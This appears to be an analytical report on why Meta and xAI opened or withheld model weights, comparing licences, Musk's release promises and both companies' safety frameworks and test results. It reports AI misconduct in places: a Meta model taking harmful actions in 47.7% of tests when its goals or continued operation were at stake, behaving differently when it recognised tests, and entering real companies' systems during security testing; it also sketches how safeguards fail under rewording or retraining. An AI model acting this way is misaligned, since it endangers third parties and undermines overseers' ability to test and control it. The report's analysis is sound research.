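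Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, had given a different impression in July. He told Big Technology, in a section of the interview headed "The Product Is the Value", that it was strategically important that "models are available". If customers choose a product mainly for reasons other than its model, and competitors can get a similar model elsewhere, Meta loses little by publishing its own. His remark fits Muse Spark Open, since developers could already download similar models, but it applies less easily to Muse Wonder, because no model available for download was as good.

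Meta also had more money at stake. Zuckerberg told Collison that Meta had decided late in 2025 to spend something like $100 billion or $200 billion before seeing the models. Wang recalled that Susan Li, the chief financial officer, took him aside many times to say that failure would be very bad financially. Witman cautions that Zuckerberg gave his figure without preparation, but reports that Meta expects capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, about twice the previous year's.

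If openness cut Meta's costs by 10%, as Zuckerberg suggested in 2024, it would save $13 billion to $14.5 billion of the 2026 budget. Meta would still have to earn most of the money back from customers. The comparison is loose, because the budget pays for data centres that Meta will use for many models. Li was also worried about the model's quality, not about its being given away. Still, a company under this pressure has a strong reason to keep a model closed if people will pay for it.

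### The small model Meta kept closed

Meta's next release, Muse Ember, is better evidence of its motives than Muse Wonder, because either condition could explain why Meta kept a frontier model closed. Muse Ember, which Meta released on 9 November, is the company's smallest and most efficient Muse model. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) recommends it for the routine work of AI agents, such as extracting information from long documents. Meta sells access through its API at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens.

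Ember scored 36 on the Artificial Analysis index. Three weeks earlier, Lambert had put the French model Mistral Large 4 at 38 and described Muse Spark Open as smarter than it. By that measure, Ember is weaker than a model whose weights Meta had just published. A general index doesn't measure how much a model could help someone make bioweapons, and Ember may not have had the extra safety training that Meta gave Muse Spark Open. Even so, it would be odd if Ember, the smaller model, were too dangerous to release when Muse Spark Open was not.

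The commercial explanation for keeping Ember closed is much simpler. Meta's main claim for Ember is that it matches the best score of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost, roughly 14 cents per task instead of 41. If anyone could download Ember, hosting companies could offer it too and compete with Meta on price.

The next table compares five models on the signs of the commercial condition that outsiders can see.

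| Model | What Meta charges | Compared with closed models | Stronger open model available | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Nothing, for nearly all companies | Close to the best | No | Open |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Nothing, for nearly all companies | Behind | Yes | Open |
| Muse Spark Open | Nothing, below the revenue limit | Behind | Yes | Open |
| Muse Wonder | API fees and subscriptions | Among the best | No | Closed |
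| Muse Ember | API fees | Strong for its price | Yes | Closed |

The price column matches the last column exactly, but the match is partly circular because it is hard to charge for a model that customers can download for free. The other two columns are more informative. Meta opened Llama 3.1 when it was close to the best closed models and no open model was stronger. It kept Muse Wonder closed in much the same position, but by 2026 Meta had a business selling access to models. Meta also kept Ember closed, although it had opened Llama 4, and both had stronger open competitors.

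Suppose that a company worried only about safety would keep a model like Ember closed 20% of the time, perhaps to avoid the work of testing it for open release, while a company that wanted to protect sales might do so 80% of the time. With these invented numbers, Ember's closure is four times as likely under the commercial motive as under the safety motive, so it is evidence for the commercial one. That evidence doesn't settle why Meta closed Muse Spark seven months earlier, when it had different information and no coding model on sale.

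Meta could still open Ember, as it eventually opened Muse Spark 1.2. If it does so only after a competitor offers a better small model at the same price, it will be hard to argue that Meta kept the weights private because of danger. The timing of a Muse Spark 1.3 release would be weaker evidence of Meta's reasons, because by the time that model is no longer worth much to Meta, other companies may also have published models that are just as dangerous.

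## Which Grok models xAI opened

Meta opened most of its models for two years before it became selective, whereas xAI has been selective from the start. It launched eleven main versions of Grok between November 2023 and September 2026 and has published the weights of two, Grok-1 and Grok-2. (SpaceX bought the company in February 2026, and it took the name SpaceX Super Intelligence that October.)

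| Model | Launch | Weights published | Licence for the weights | xAI's best model at that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | 3 November 2023 | 17 March 2024 | Apache 2.0 | Grok-1; Grok-1.5 followed 11 days later |
| Grok-1.5 | 28 March 2024 | No | None | |
| Grok-2 | 13 August 2024 | 23 August 2025 | xAI Community License | Grok 4, two generations ahead |
| Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | No, despite a promise | None | |
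| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | No | None | |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | No | None | |
| Grok 4.20 | February 2026 | No | None | |
| Grok 4.3 | 17 April 2026 | No | None | |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | No | None | |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | No | None | |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | No | None | |

xAI also kept its smaller and faster variants closed, including Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 Fast, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Grok (xAI)*, a wiki article with a chronology up to July 2026.

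### What people could download

Grok-1 has 314 billion parameters and uses about a quarter of them for each token. xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024) describes the published file as the raw base model from a training run that ended in October 2023, so the public could not download the chatbot built on it. A base model can continue a text, but it has had no further training to hold a conversation or refuse a request.

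Grok-1 was the best model xAI had launched when it published the weights, but the company must have had a better one almost ready. Grok-1.5, which it announced 11 days later, scored 50.6% on a test of competition mathematics, compared with 23.9% for Grok-1.

The second release was a finished chat model. Musk called it Grok 2.5, but xAI's repository is titled *Grok 2* and describes it as a model that xAI trained and used in 2024. The files take up about 500 gigabytes, and running the model requires eight graphics processors with more than 40 gigabytes of memory each, which a university laboratory could manage but hardly any household could.

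By August 2025, Grok-2 was well behind both xAI's own newer models and the best open ones. xAI had trained Grok 3 with about ten times as much computing power and had since launched Grok 4. Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* listed four Chinese model families as the leading open models, including DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2. A year later, few people were using Grok-2. xAI's repository showed 7,813 downloads in the previous month, and none of the hosting services connected to the repository's site offered the model.

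### The dated promises

Musk has made four public promises to open a Grok model that were specific enough to check, though one had only a loose deadline.

| Date of promise | What Musk said | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March 2024 | xAI would open Grok "this week" | About 17 March 2024 | Kept on 17 March |
| February 2025 | xAI would open Grok-2 once Grok 3 was stable, probably in a few months | Roughly mid-2025 | Opened six months later |
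| Early August 2025 | xAI would open Grok-2 "next week" | About 16 August 2025 | About a week late |
| 23 August 2025 | "Grok 3 will be made open source in about 6 months" | About 23 February 2026 | Still closed in early December 2026 |

TechRadar's *Elon Musk's Grok AI has now been open sourced* noted the first promise when xAI kept it. Musk made the second at the launch of Grok 3, where he also said that xAI would generally open the previous version once the next one was fully out. When he set the one-week deadline in August, he said the company had been too busy dealing with urgent problems to release the model earlier.

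The promise about Grok 3 is the one Musk did not keep. *xAI open sources Grok 2.5 model on Hugging Face* (Çıtak, 2025) reproduces his post, which set no conditions about safety, sales or the progress of later models. The Daily Star's *Musk says xAI open sources Grok 2.5* (2025) reported the deadline as "within the next six months", slightly stricter than what he wrote. A delay of more than nine months misses the deadline even on a generous reading of "about".

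Under Musk's general rule, xAI should have opened Grok 3 even earlier, because Grok 4 was fully out in the summer of 2025. xAI has launched six more main versions since then. On 15 May 2026 the company retired the original Grok 3 and Grok 4 from its API and redirected requests for them to Grok 4.3. Developers who had built on Grok 3 could then neither use the original through xAI nor run their own copy.

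Musk's latest promise about openness was to publish the entire codebase of his social network X, as Mullick (2026) reports in *Elon Musk pledges to make X open source after Grok backlash*. Publishing that code would show how X works, but it would not give anyone a Grok model.

### Six months from when?

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in November 2023, Musk suggested opening models after a delay of perhaps six months, but he didn't say when the delay would begin. The releases can be measured from either of two starting points. The figures for Grok 3 run to 5 December 2026.

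| Model | Time from its launch to open release | Time from its successor's launch to open release |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | 4.4 months | Opened 11 days before its successor |
| Grok-2 | 12.3 months | 6.1 months |
| Grok 3 | 21.6 months and still closed | 16.9 months and still closed |

xAI opened Grok-1 before the six-month mark, whether counted from the model's launch or from its replacement. It opened Grok-2 a year after launch, but almost exactly six months after Grok 3 replaced it. In August 2025 a listener could reasonably have concluded that Musk meant six months after replacement and that xAI was following the rule.

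xAI did not apply the six-month delay Musk suggested to its later models. If it had opened every main version six months after launch, Grok-1.5, 3, 4, 4.1, 4.20 and 4.3, all of which it has kept closed, would have been open by December 2026. If the delay had started when a newer version arrived, all of these except Grok 4.3 would have been open by then. Keeping Grok 3 closed broke a promise. Keeping the others closed did not, because Musk had only suggested the six-month delay, but it shows that what he said was a poor guide to what xAI would publish.

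### From Apache to a revocable licence

xAI released its two open models under very different terms. Grok-1 has an Apache 2.0 licence, the open-source licence that Meta later chose for Muse Glimmer. The licence lets developers use Grok-1 commercially and train other models with it, and it is permanent as long as they follow its terms.

Grok-2's licence is much tighter. The version dated 4 November 2025 allows commercial use if a company and its affiliates follow xAI's acceptable use policy (xAI, 2025), so Beebom was wrong to call the licence non-commercial, at least for that version. But xAI can revoke the licence, and it ends immediately if the user breaks the terms. The user must then delete every copy. The licence also ends if the user sues anyone for infringing intellectual property through the model, unless the other side sued first.

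The licence forbids developers from using Grok-2 or its output to train or improve any other general-purpose AI model, and allows them only to fine-tune Grok-2 itself. But two sections later, it says the agreement imposes no restrictions on any use of the output. These clauses conflict on whether a developer may train a small model on Grok-2's answers, so a cautious developer would use a different model's answers. Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* quotes the AI engineer Tim Kellogg calling the terms "anti-competitive".

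Meta had dropped a similar ban from its Llama licence in July 2024, more than a year before xAI adopted this one. xAI's licence forbids others from distilling Grok, and its *Terms of Service* prohibit paying customers from using Grok's output to develop competing models. Yet Musk testified in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, that xAI had "partly" used distillation from OpenAI's models to develop Grok.

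Neither release included training data or the code that xAI used for training. The technology site Verdict noted that the Grok-1 release left out the data, and *xAI just released a 314B MoE model called Grok-1. So what?* (Asif, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes the released code as a "barebones" program for running the model. For Grok-2, the European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* records no training code, no information about the data and no base model. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gives the company zero for disclosing how it acquires data. By Musk's own account, xAI withheld the most valuable part, since he had told Fridman that choosing the data is most of the work.

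Grok-1 is therefore an open-weight model with an open-source licence, while Grok-2 is only open-weight. Tech Newsday's *xAI Issues Open-Source Grok 2.5* makes the same complaint about the second release and contrasts that release with Musk's attack on OpenAI three months earlier for becoming "closed source".

### Principle, rivalry and cheap old models

Musk is known as an advocate of open AI. The headline of Morris's *Elon Musk, longtime defender of open-source AI, is bringing advertising* (2025) still described him that way on 8 August 2025, when Grok-1 was the only Grok model xAI had opened. Someone acting mainly on principle would publish models on a regular schedule, whatever was in the news, and would have little reason to tighten the licence, but xAI published its models irregularly and tightened the licence.

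Musk's quarrel with OpenAI explains the timing of the releases better. He sued the company on 29 February 2024, claiming that it had abandoned its original mission. On 5 March OpenAI published a 2016 email in which its co-founder Ilya Sutskever had told him it would be fine not to share the science as they got closer to building AI. Musk's reply, "Yup," made him look inconsistent, because his own chatbot was closed too. On 11 March he promised to open Grok. DailyAI's *Elon Musk’s xAI open sources its LLM Grok-1* (2024) reports that after the release he asked ChatGPT's account on X to "Tell us more about the 'Open' part of OpenAI".

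OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025, and Musk almost immediately promised to open Grok-2 the following week. He had already planned to open it, but OpenAI's release probably made him hurry.

Rivalry can't explain why Grok 3 stayed closed, though. Musk's case against OpenAI went to trial in April 2026, two months after the promised deadline for opening Grok 3. Releasing the model would have been useful publicity for Musk while he accused OpenAI of secrecy, and missing the deadline made it easy for OpenAI to criticize him.

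The third possibility is that xAI opens models when it has little to lose by doing so. This fits Grok-2, which few customers would have paid for by August 2025, and to some extent Grok-1, which was about to be replaced. But xAI should also have had little to lose by opening Grok 3 by the time it retired that model in May 2026. Having little to lose seems to be necessary for xAI to open a model, but it isn't enough.

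xAI may have had a competitive reason to keep Grok 3 closed despite the model's age. Musk said in November 2025 that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were both based on a model with 3 trillion parameters. If they shared a foundation, publishing Grok 3 in February 2026 would have given competitors much of Grok 4, which xAI was still selling. That reason became weaker in May, when xAI retired Grok 4 too, unless later versions build on the same foundation. xAI hasn't published enough about the models' design for outsiders to know which ones share a foundation.

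Neglect is an equally plausible explanation. SpaceX took over xAI three weeks before the deadline, and the last of Musk's co-founders left by the end of March. Releasing a model takes some work, and xAI, which had been too busy to publish Grok-2 on time, was now being reorganised. Grok 3 may have stayed closed only because nobody had the job of releasing it.

xAI's open release in 2026 was the code for its programming tool, Grok Build, which it published after a scandal. In July, users discovered that the tool was uploading whole folders from their computers to the company's servers. Willison (2026) writes in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* that one user reported losing control of security keys and a password database this way. Within about a day, xAI disabled the uploads and released the code under Apache 2.0. Programmers could then check what the tool sent, but the Grok models that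 answered its requests remained closed.

The most likely account combines these explanations: Musk likes the idea of openness, sees little value in old models, and acts on these views when openness is part of a public argument he wants to win. His disputes would then be a somewhat better guide to xAI's releases than his general statements, which would predict them poorly.

### Risk as a reason to withhold

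In its statements about opening Grok models, xAI treated openness as a question of timing, even though Musk puts the chance of AI ending humanity at 10% to 20%. The Grok-1 announcement doesn't mention catastrophic risk. The Grok-2 page covers downloading, running and licensing the model but reports no safety tests. When Musk promised to open Grok 3, he named no test that it would have to pass first, and he didn't cite danger as the reason for holding back Grok-2 in the meantime.

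Publishing Grok-1 and Grok-2 without such a discussion probably did little harm, because both were weaker than other models people could soon download or already had. But when xAI released Grok-2, 18 days after OpenAI published gpt-oss, it reported no tests comparable to OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss. Grok-2's licence instead makes users responsible for "appropriate safety measures, including filters and human oversight", which a malicious user would leave out.

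xAI is also unlikely to have kept Grok 3 closed because the model was dangerous. It offered Grok 3 to free users within days of launch, and by the summer of 2026 anyone could download much newer Chinese models, including Kimi K3. A version without safeguards could still be more dangerous than the service xAI ran, so the company might have found a problem when it tested the weights. If so, it would have had a respectable reason for breaking Musk's promise and a strong incentive to state it.

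## Meta's written safety rules and what its tests found

When Patel asked Zuckerberg in April 2024 for a written finding that would rule out open release, Meta had no such document. The next month it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges by AI companies, and in February 2025 it published its *Frontier AI Framework* in line with them. The *Frontier AI Framework* covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons (Meta, 2025). Meta replaced it with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in April 2026, on the day Muse Spark launched. The new framework added a third risk, loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and have no feasible way to regain that ability.

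Both versions start from outcomes that Meta wants to prevent. Meta writes scenarios that could lead to each outcome. In one, a small group with little or moderate skill becomes able to do complex laboratory work. Meta then judges how much a model would help someone carry out each scenario, and rates the model moderate, high or critical accordingly.

By October 2026 Meta was applying rules it called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. It rated Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1 under the April version.

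### From "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations"

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | "Release" | "Deploy" |
| High | "Do not release": the model gives "significant uplift" towards a scenario | "Deploy with mitigations": releasing the model "could substantially contribute" to a scenario |
| Critical | "Stop development": the model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | "Develop with Mitigations": further development could contribute to a scenario, or release could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
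| A harm counts as new if | Existing tools cannot cause it | Existing tools other than general-purpose AI cannot cause it |
| Who approves a release | "A leadership team" | The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk |
| What Meta publishes | Model cards and research papers | A preparedness report for each frontier release |

The change in the label for high risk loosened Meta's rules less in practice than the wording suggests. In 2025 Meta already planned to add safeguards to a high-risk model until the risk was moderate, at which point it could release the model. The 2026 version makes this explicit by allowing Meta to release a high-risk model "only if sufficient mitigations are defined, implemented and validated".

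Meta loosened the rule for critical models more. In 2025 it promised to pause development while it investigated and to resume only once it had adequate safeguards. In 2026 it replaced the automatic pause with a promise to continue "only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels". In both versions, Meta promised to protect a critical model's weights only as far as was "commercially practicable".

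At the same time, Meta made it easier for a model to reach the higher ratings. The 2025 version said that a model uniquely enabled a scenario if the scenario would not happen without that particular model. Under a literal reading, two companies with equally dangerous models could each say that theirs was not unique. The 2025 cyberattack scenario also required a model to break into a fully patched network protected by the best available practices, while the 2026 scenario required it to break into a network with only the security typical of its kind.

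The new baseline matters most for open weights. Under the 2025 wording, a Chinese model that anyone could download might count as an existing tool, so a similar model from Meta would count as adding no new danger. In 2026 Meta compared the harm with what people could do "without access to general-purpose AI", and it made the same comparison in its cyberattack scenarios. At least on paper, Meta therefore gave up the argument that others have already published something as dangerous, which is one of the best arguments for opening a model that is no longer the most capable.

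### Numbers, and a fine-tuning test

Patel had wanted a concrete finding, but in 2025 Meta wrote that the science of evaluation was "not sufficiently robust" to give definitive figures for how much a model helps an attacker, and it left the judgement to senior staff. The second version of Meta's safety rules includes some numbers.

For hacking, Meta begins with simple challenges, such as breaking into one vulnerable machine. It gives the model ten attempts at each challenge and counts it as solved if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of succeeding, the model's chance of solving the challenge is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰. Meta's trigger is 75%, which a model reaches when *p* is only about 13%. If a model passes this trigger in any category, it gets a provisional high rating, and Meta will not release it as planned until Meta has run harder tests. The rating becomes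 final if the model can, for example, take over a realistic corporate network without setting off standard alarms.

This is a sensitive trigger, and outsiders could check a result against it. It is not quite what Patel asked for, because it leads to more testing and then safeguards, not directly to a decision to keep the weights private.

Meta gives no comparable figure for biology. It compares models with human experts where it can, and its published numbers concern refusals. As an illustration, it would require a model to refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the questions in a test about biological weapons, and at least 40% when testers use typical tricks to get around its safeguards. The second threshold is low, since a model could meet it while giving harmful answers to up to 60% of those attempts.

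Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) says that open and closed models are held to the same standards, but that testers have to consider different attackers. For a closed model, Meta considers people who try to trick it through an app or programming interface. For an open one, it also considers "adversaries capable of modifying model behavior through continued training". If Meta might publish a model's weights, it promises to do such training itself, on the dangerous subject, to estimate the most that an attacker could get out of the model.

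That is close to the test in Patel's 2024 hypothetical, in which evaluators could fine-tune the model before Meta decided. It also addresses his objection that users can remove safeguards, provided Meta runs the test and acts on the result.

### Muse Spark's results

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is the fullest public account of how the company has used these rules. It covers the model that Meta launched in its Meta AI assistant in April 2026. Meta rated the model high for chemical and biological risk before safeguards, and moderate or lower for hacking and loss of control.

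Muse Spark scored 49.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than twice the expert virologists' average and about the same as GPT-5.4. Meta was more concerned by the results of tests on the steps that usually stop attackers: acquiring, producing and delivering a chemical or biological weapon, and the practical side of carrying out an attack. Meta compared Muse Spark with three open models that it didn't name.

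| Test (score, %) | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out an attack | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

Open model A did better than Muse Spark on biological threats and equally well on carrying out an attack. Anyone who could run model A therefore already had much of the help that worried Meta. Meta might have used this under the 2025 wording to argue that publishing Muse Spark would add little danger, but it could not do so under the 2026 wording, because the baseline leaves out other AI models.

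Meta gave Muse Spark a high rating because it could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to building a weapon. This is a cautious standard, and Meta did not claim that the model would let someone build a weapon. The rating is still stronger evidence of risk than Wang's remark to Bloomberg that early training had triggered warnings, because it applies to the finished model.

Muse Spark was worse at hacking than its competitors. It solved 65.4% of the challenges in a standard set on the first attempt, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93%. Muse Spark also failed all ten scenarios in a harder test of complex attacks.

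The results on loss of control are mixed. Meta found that Muse Spark could not do the long, creative research needed to speed up AI development beyond the company's ability to test it, and that it struggled to pursue a hidden goal while doing another task. But on a test of how AI agents behave when their goals or continued operation are at stake, Muse Spark took harmful actions 47.7% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 51.4% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 took no harmful actions. Meta considered Muse Spark's result acceptable because the model lacked the ability to do much with these tendencies, but that reasoning needs to be checked again for each more capable model.

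Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, found that Muse Spark recognised tests as tests more often than any other model Apollo had seen. A model that behaves well only under observation can pass a test and still misbehave later. Meta checked for this and found that awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous abilities. References to being tested appeared in 19.8% of Muse Spark's samples from public benchmarks, but in only 2% of those from Meta's own. Meta's private tests are therefore probably more trustworthy, though Meta acknowledged that a sophisticated enough model could fool those too.

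### Safeguards that stay on Meta's computers

Meta lowered its rating of Muse Spark's chemical and biological risk to moderate after adding three safeguards: refusals, a system to detect and deter people who keep trying to misuse the model, and monitoring of users' behaviour over longer periods. The assistant refused or safely answered 98% of the questions in the biological weapons test, compared with 80% in Meta's illustration.

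When someone downloads a model's weights, the only safeguard that comes with them is the model's trained tendency to refuse. Suppose an attacker repeatedly rewords a dangerous request, and each version has an independent 2% chance of getting an answer. If Meta bans the account after ten attempts, the attacker has an 18% chance of succeeding. With a private copy and 100 attempts, the chance is 87%. Real attempts are not independent, and a useful weapon takes more than one answer, but monitoring clearly provides much of the protection. An attacker with the weights can also retrain the model to answer, which makes rewording requests unnecessary.

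Meta's April rules also discourage opening a high-risk model in another way. They require Meta to tighten access to the model's weights and protect them from theft, which would make little sense if Meta then published them. Read literally, the rules mean that any model rated high-risk before safeguards must stay closed, no matter how well it refuses harmful requests.

Meta had a sufficient safety reason to keep Muse Spark closed, and the evidence for that reason is stronger than the explanation an executive gave two months later. Zuckerberg had said he would hold back a model whose harms Meta could not mitigate. Meta could mitigate Muse Spark's harms if it kept the model closed, but not if it released the weights, because the mitigations depended on Meta's control of the service.

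That doesn't show that the rating led Meta to keep Muse Spark closed. Meta tested the model for use in its own app and wrote, "Our assessment does not include malicious fine-tuning scenarios," because it assumed that users would not have the weights. It also postponed a full assessment of whether the model could help experts develop a new kind of biological weapon until a future release required one. Meta's own rules would have required it to account for attackers who retrain the model if it had been seriously considering an open release. The published assessment therefore covers a model that Meta already planned to keep closed. Meta may have made that decision because of early results, before the final tests, as Wang's account implies, or for commercial reasons.

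Testers used a version of Muse Spark without alignment training, so their results show roughly what a user could get from a copy that no longer refuses requests, but not what an attacker could add by training the model on specialised data.

Later versions of Muse Spark got similar or worse ratings. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* keeps the high rating for a variant of the first model. By July, Meta could no longer rule out high risk in hacking either, according to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*. For Muse Wonder, Meta could not rule out high chemical and biological risk before safeguards, but rated all the remaining risks moderate or lower with safeguards in place, according to the model card as reported by Pogorelec (2026) in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*.

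| Model | Weights | High risk found or not ruled out before safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | Closed | Chemical and biological |
| Muse Spark Contemplating | Closed | Chemical and biological |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed | Chemical and biological; hacking |
| Muse Wonder | Closed | Chemical and biological |
| Muse Spark Open | Open | Not given in Meta's launch announcement |

Meta released all of these models in some form. A high rating has led it to add safeguards but has never been shown to stop a launch. All four models with a published high rating are closed. The safety condition would predict this, but so would the commercial condition, since the four were Meta's best models when they came out.

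### How version 1.2 passed

Muse Spark Open is a better test because Meta published its weights. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as version 1.2. Meta had been unable to rule out high risk in two areas for the previous version, 1.1, and it would be surprising if version 1.2 had much less knowledge of pathogens or hacking.

In October Meta wrote that it had given the open model extra safety training because open weights carry particular risks, and that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". That could be true in three ways.

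Meta may have found safety training that is very hard to undo, which would be an important advance on earlier defences. The evidence would be an experiment in which skilled testers tried to recover the dangerous abilities by retraining the model and failed.

It is also possible that the version Meta published had less dangerous knowledge to recover. In April Meta listed data filtering among its protections, but Muse Spark got a high rating despite whatever filtering Meta did for it. If Meta filtered more for the open version, that version should get a lower rating before safeguards.

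Or Meta may have judged the release differently, either because the October rules differ from the April ones or because stronger Chinese models were already available. The second reason would persuade many people, but Meta had excluded other AI models from its baseline only six months earlier, so it would need to explain the change.

The launch announcement doesn't show which of these happened. Meta reported "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" but did not say in the announcement whether anyone had tried to remove them by fine-tuning. It also encouraged developers there to customise the model with PyTorch's training tools, which PyTorch says support both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Those tools have many ordinary uses, but they also make it easier to remove the safeguards, which is the attack that matters most for an open model.

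Meta's April rules called for much the same experiment that OpenAI had run on gpt-oss. If Meta ran it on Muse Spark Open and the model stayed below the high level, the company applied the safety condition properly. If Meta relied on the model's refusals instead, it repeated the mistake Patel had pointed out in 2024, and the release may have broken the promise.

The timing of the evidence is also a problem. Meta referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon". It made the same promise about Muse Wonder, and its report on the first Muse Spark is dated 20 days after the launch. A late report matters more for an open model because Meta cannot withdraw the weights if outsiders find an error in the report. In April, Meta had said that moving a model from closed to open release, for example, would call for a prompt update to its preparedness report.

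### The model that entered a real company's systems

In the summer of 2026, a Meta model was among the AI models that got into real companies' systems during security tests. This probably didn't cross any of the lines in Meta's rules. The hacking outcomes in those rules involve large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, and loss of control means that people cannot regain command of the system. A model that enters the wrong network and then stops when the test ends has caused none of these outcomes. But the incident shows a weakness in how Meta measures the danger. Its hardest tests use networks with standard defences, and Muse Spark received a moderate rating partly because it failed at complex attacks. A model that can't beat a well-defended network may still get into the systems of the many companies that are careless about security.

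A decision about release also could not have prevented the incident, because it happened earlier. Zuckerberg's safety condition concerns which models Meta gives away, but this damage came from a model its own testers were using. The relevant protections are isolated test computers, limits on what an agent can access, and someone watching it. Meta's April rules cover internal use. They also require Meta to update a model's preparedness report if it was involved in a major incident, although Meta decides what counts as major.

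Publishing the weights of a similar model would make such accidents harder to trace. Meta can check its own logs to see what its model did. If a small company runs an open copy as an agent and the agent accidentally enters a hospital's network, the hospital may never learn which model it was.

### Who can stop a release

Meta's April rules formally put Wang, as chief AI officer, in charge of overseeing testing and mitigation and approving the release of frontier models. Meta also names the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk as the key decision-makers for Muse Spark's ratings, which they set after consulting legal, policy, risk and compliance staff. Because Wang was describing judgements that were formally his, his public explanations are more informative than his uncertain position under Zuckerberg suggested.

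The arrangement is awkward because Wang leads the laboratory that builds the models and also supervises the director who assesses them. If a launch is late and a test result is ambiguous, the same person has to make the cautious choice and answer for the delay. Meta has some checks on this. An internal governance group periodically reviews its risk practices, and employees can report violations anonymously, but those reports go to Wang and the director as well as to the governance group.

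In April, the board oversaw Meta's product and regulatory compliance, but the rules gave it no vote on particular models or on the thresholds. Zuckerberg promised a larger role in his August essay, writing that independent directors would approve the criteria for releasing models.

The directors have less power if they approve the criteria for releases than if they approve each release. If they agreed that Meta may release a model's weights only when its risk is moderate after safeguards, Wang's staff would still decide whether to count a safeguard that users can remove, and that choice could determine whether the model qualifies. The directors would have much more influence if they required Meta to rate an open model after a determined attempt to retrain it, and to publish the rating before releasing the weights. They could adopt such a rule without knowing much about biology.

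Zuckerberg could still replace directors who were too strict, but he would have to do it publicly, which the 2024 arrangement did not require. When Meta opened Muse Spark two months after the essay, the company cited the thresholds in its framework and did not mention the directors in its announcement.

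## xAI's written safety rules, testing and incidents

xAI has published four versions of its safety rules since February 2025. The first version had the most specific limits on the danger Musk fears most, that people will lose control of AI, but it was a draft that never applied to a launch.

### The draft and its successors

xAI signed the same voluntary pledges as Meta in May 2024. In its first draft framework, xAI (2025) named two dangers, malicious use and loss of control. On misuse, it concentrated on events that could kill more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It listed six public tests of dangerous knowledge and skills, suggested a limit for each, and wrote that its safeguards would be adequate only if Grok stayed within the limits. This was closer to what Patel had asked of Zuckerberg than the framework Meta published that month. But the figures were only examples,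 and xAI reserved the right to release a model that exceeded a limit if the expected benefits outweighed the risks.

xAI promised an updated version within three months. It missed the deadline, as Wiggers (2025) reported in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, and published the next version in August.

| | February 2025 (draft) | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks named | Malicious use, loss of control | The same | The same, with California's definition of catastrophic risk | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation |
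| Limit on misuse | Example scores on six tests | Grok answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions | The same | No number |
| Limit on loss of control | Example limits on lying, seeking power, spreading copies and resisting correction | Grok is dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on one test | The same | No number |
| If running a system would make a catastrophe much likelier | xAI "would" shut it down | xAI "may" shut it down | xAI "may" shut it down | xAI "may" shut it down |

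The August version (xAI, 2025) keeps one of the draft's limits, on lying, and adds one on restricted questions. It sets no special test for models whose weights xAI plans to publish, although xAI published Grok-2's weights three days later.

xAI (2025) dated the December version two days before California's AI transparency law took effect, and wrote that it complied with that law. The legal definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control and contributes to mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. xAI also said that it reviews dangers such as evading oversight before it uses a model widely inside the company. That is a real improvement, because a model could escape control before any customer had used it.

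xAI (2026) based the June version on the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. It promised to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and to run a full risk assessment at least once a year. It also plans to protect its models from state-sponsored thieves, whereas in 2025 it had aimed only to stop thieves without a state behind them. These are stricter promises than before, but xAI removed both numerical limits. It still refers to thresholds and risk tiers without giving them, so outsiders have nothing to compare with a test result.

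xAI later published scores for Grok 4, most of them in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), that can be compared with the draft's example limits.

| Test | Example limit in the draft | Grok 4 without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 60% |
| Hazardous biology knowledge (WMDP-Bio) | 65% | 87% |
| Repairing laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 50% | 76% |
| Finding errors in protocols (BioLP-bench) | 20% | 47% |
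| Hacking contests (Cybench) | 30% | 43% |
| Hazardous hacking knowledge (WMDP-Cyber) | 50% | 79% |

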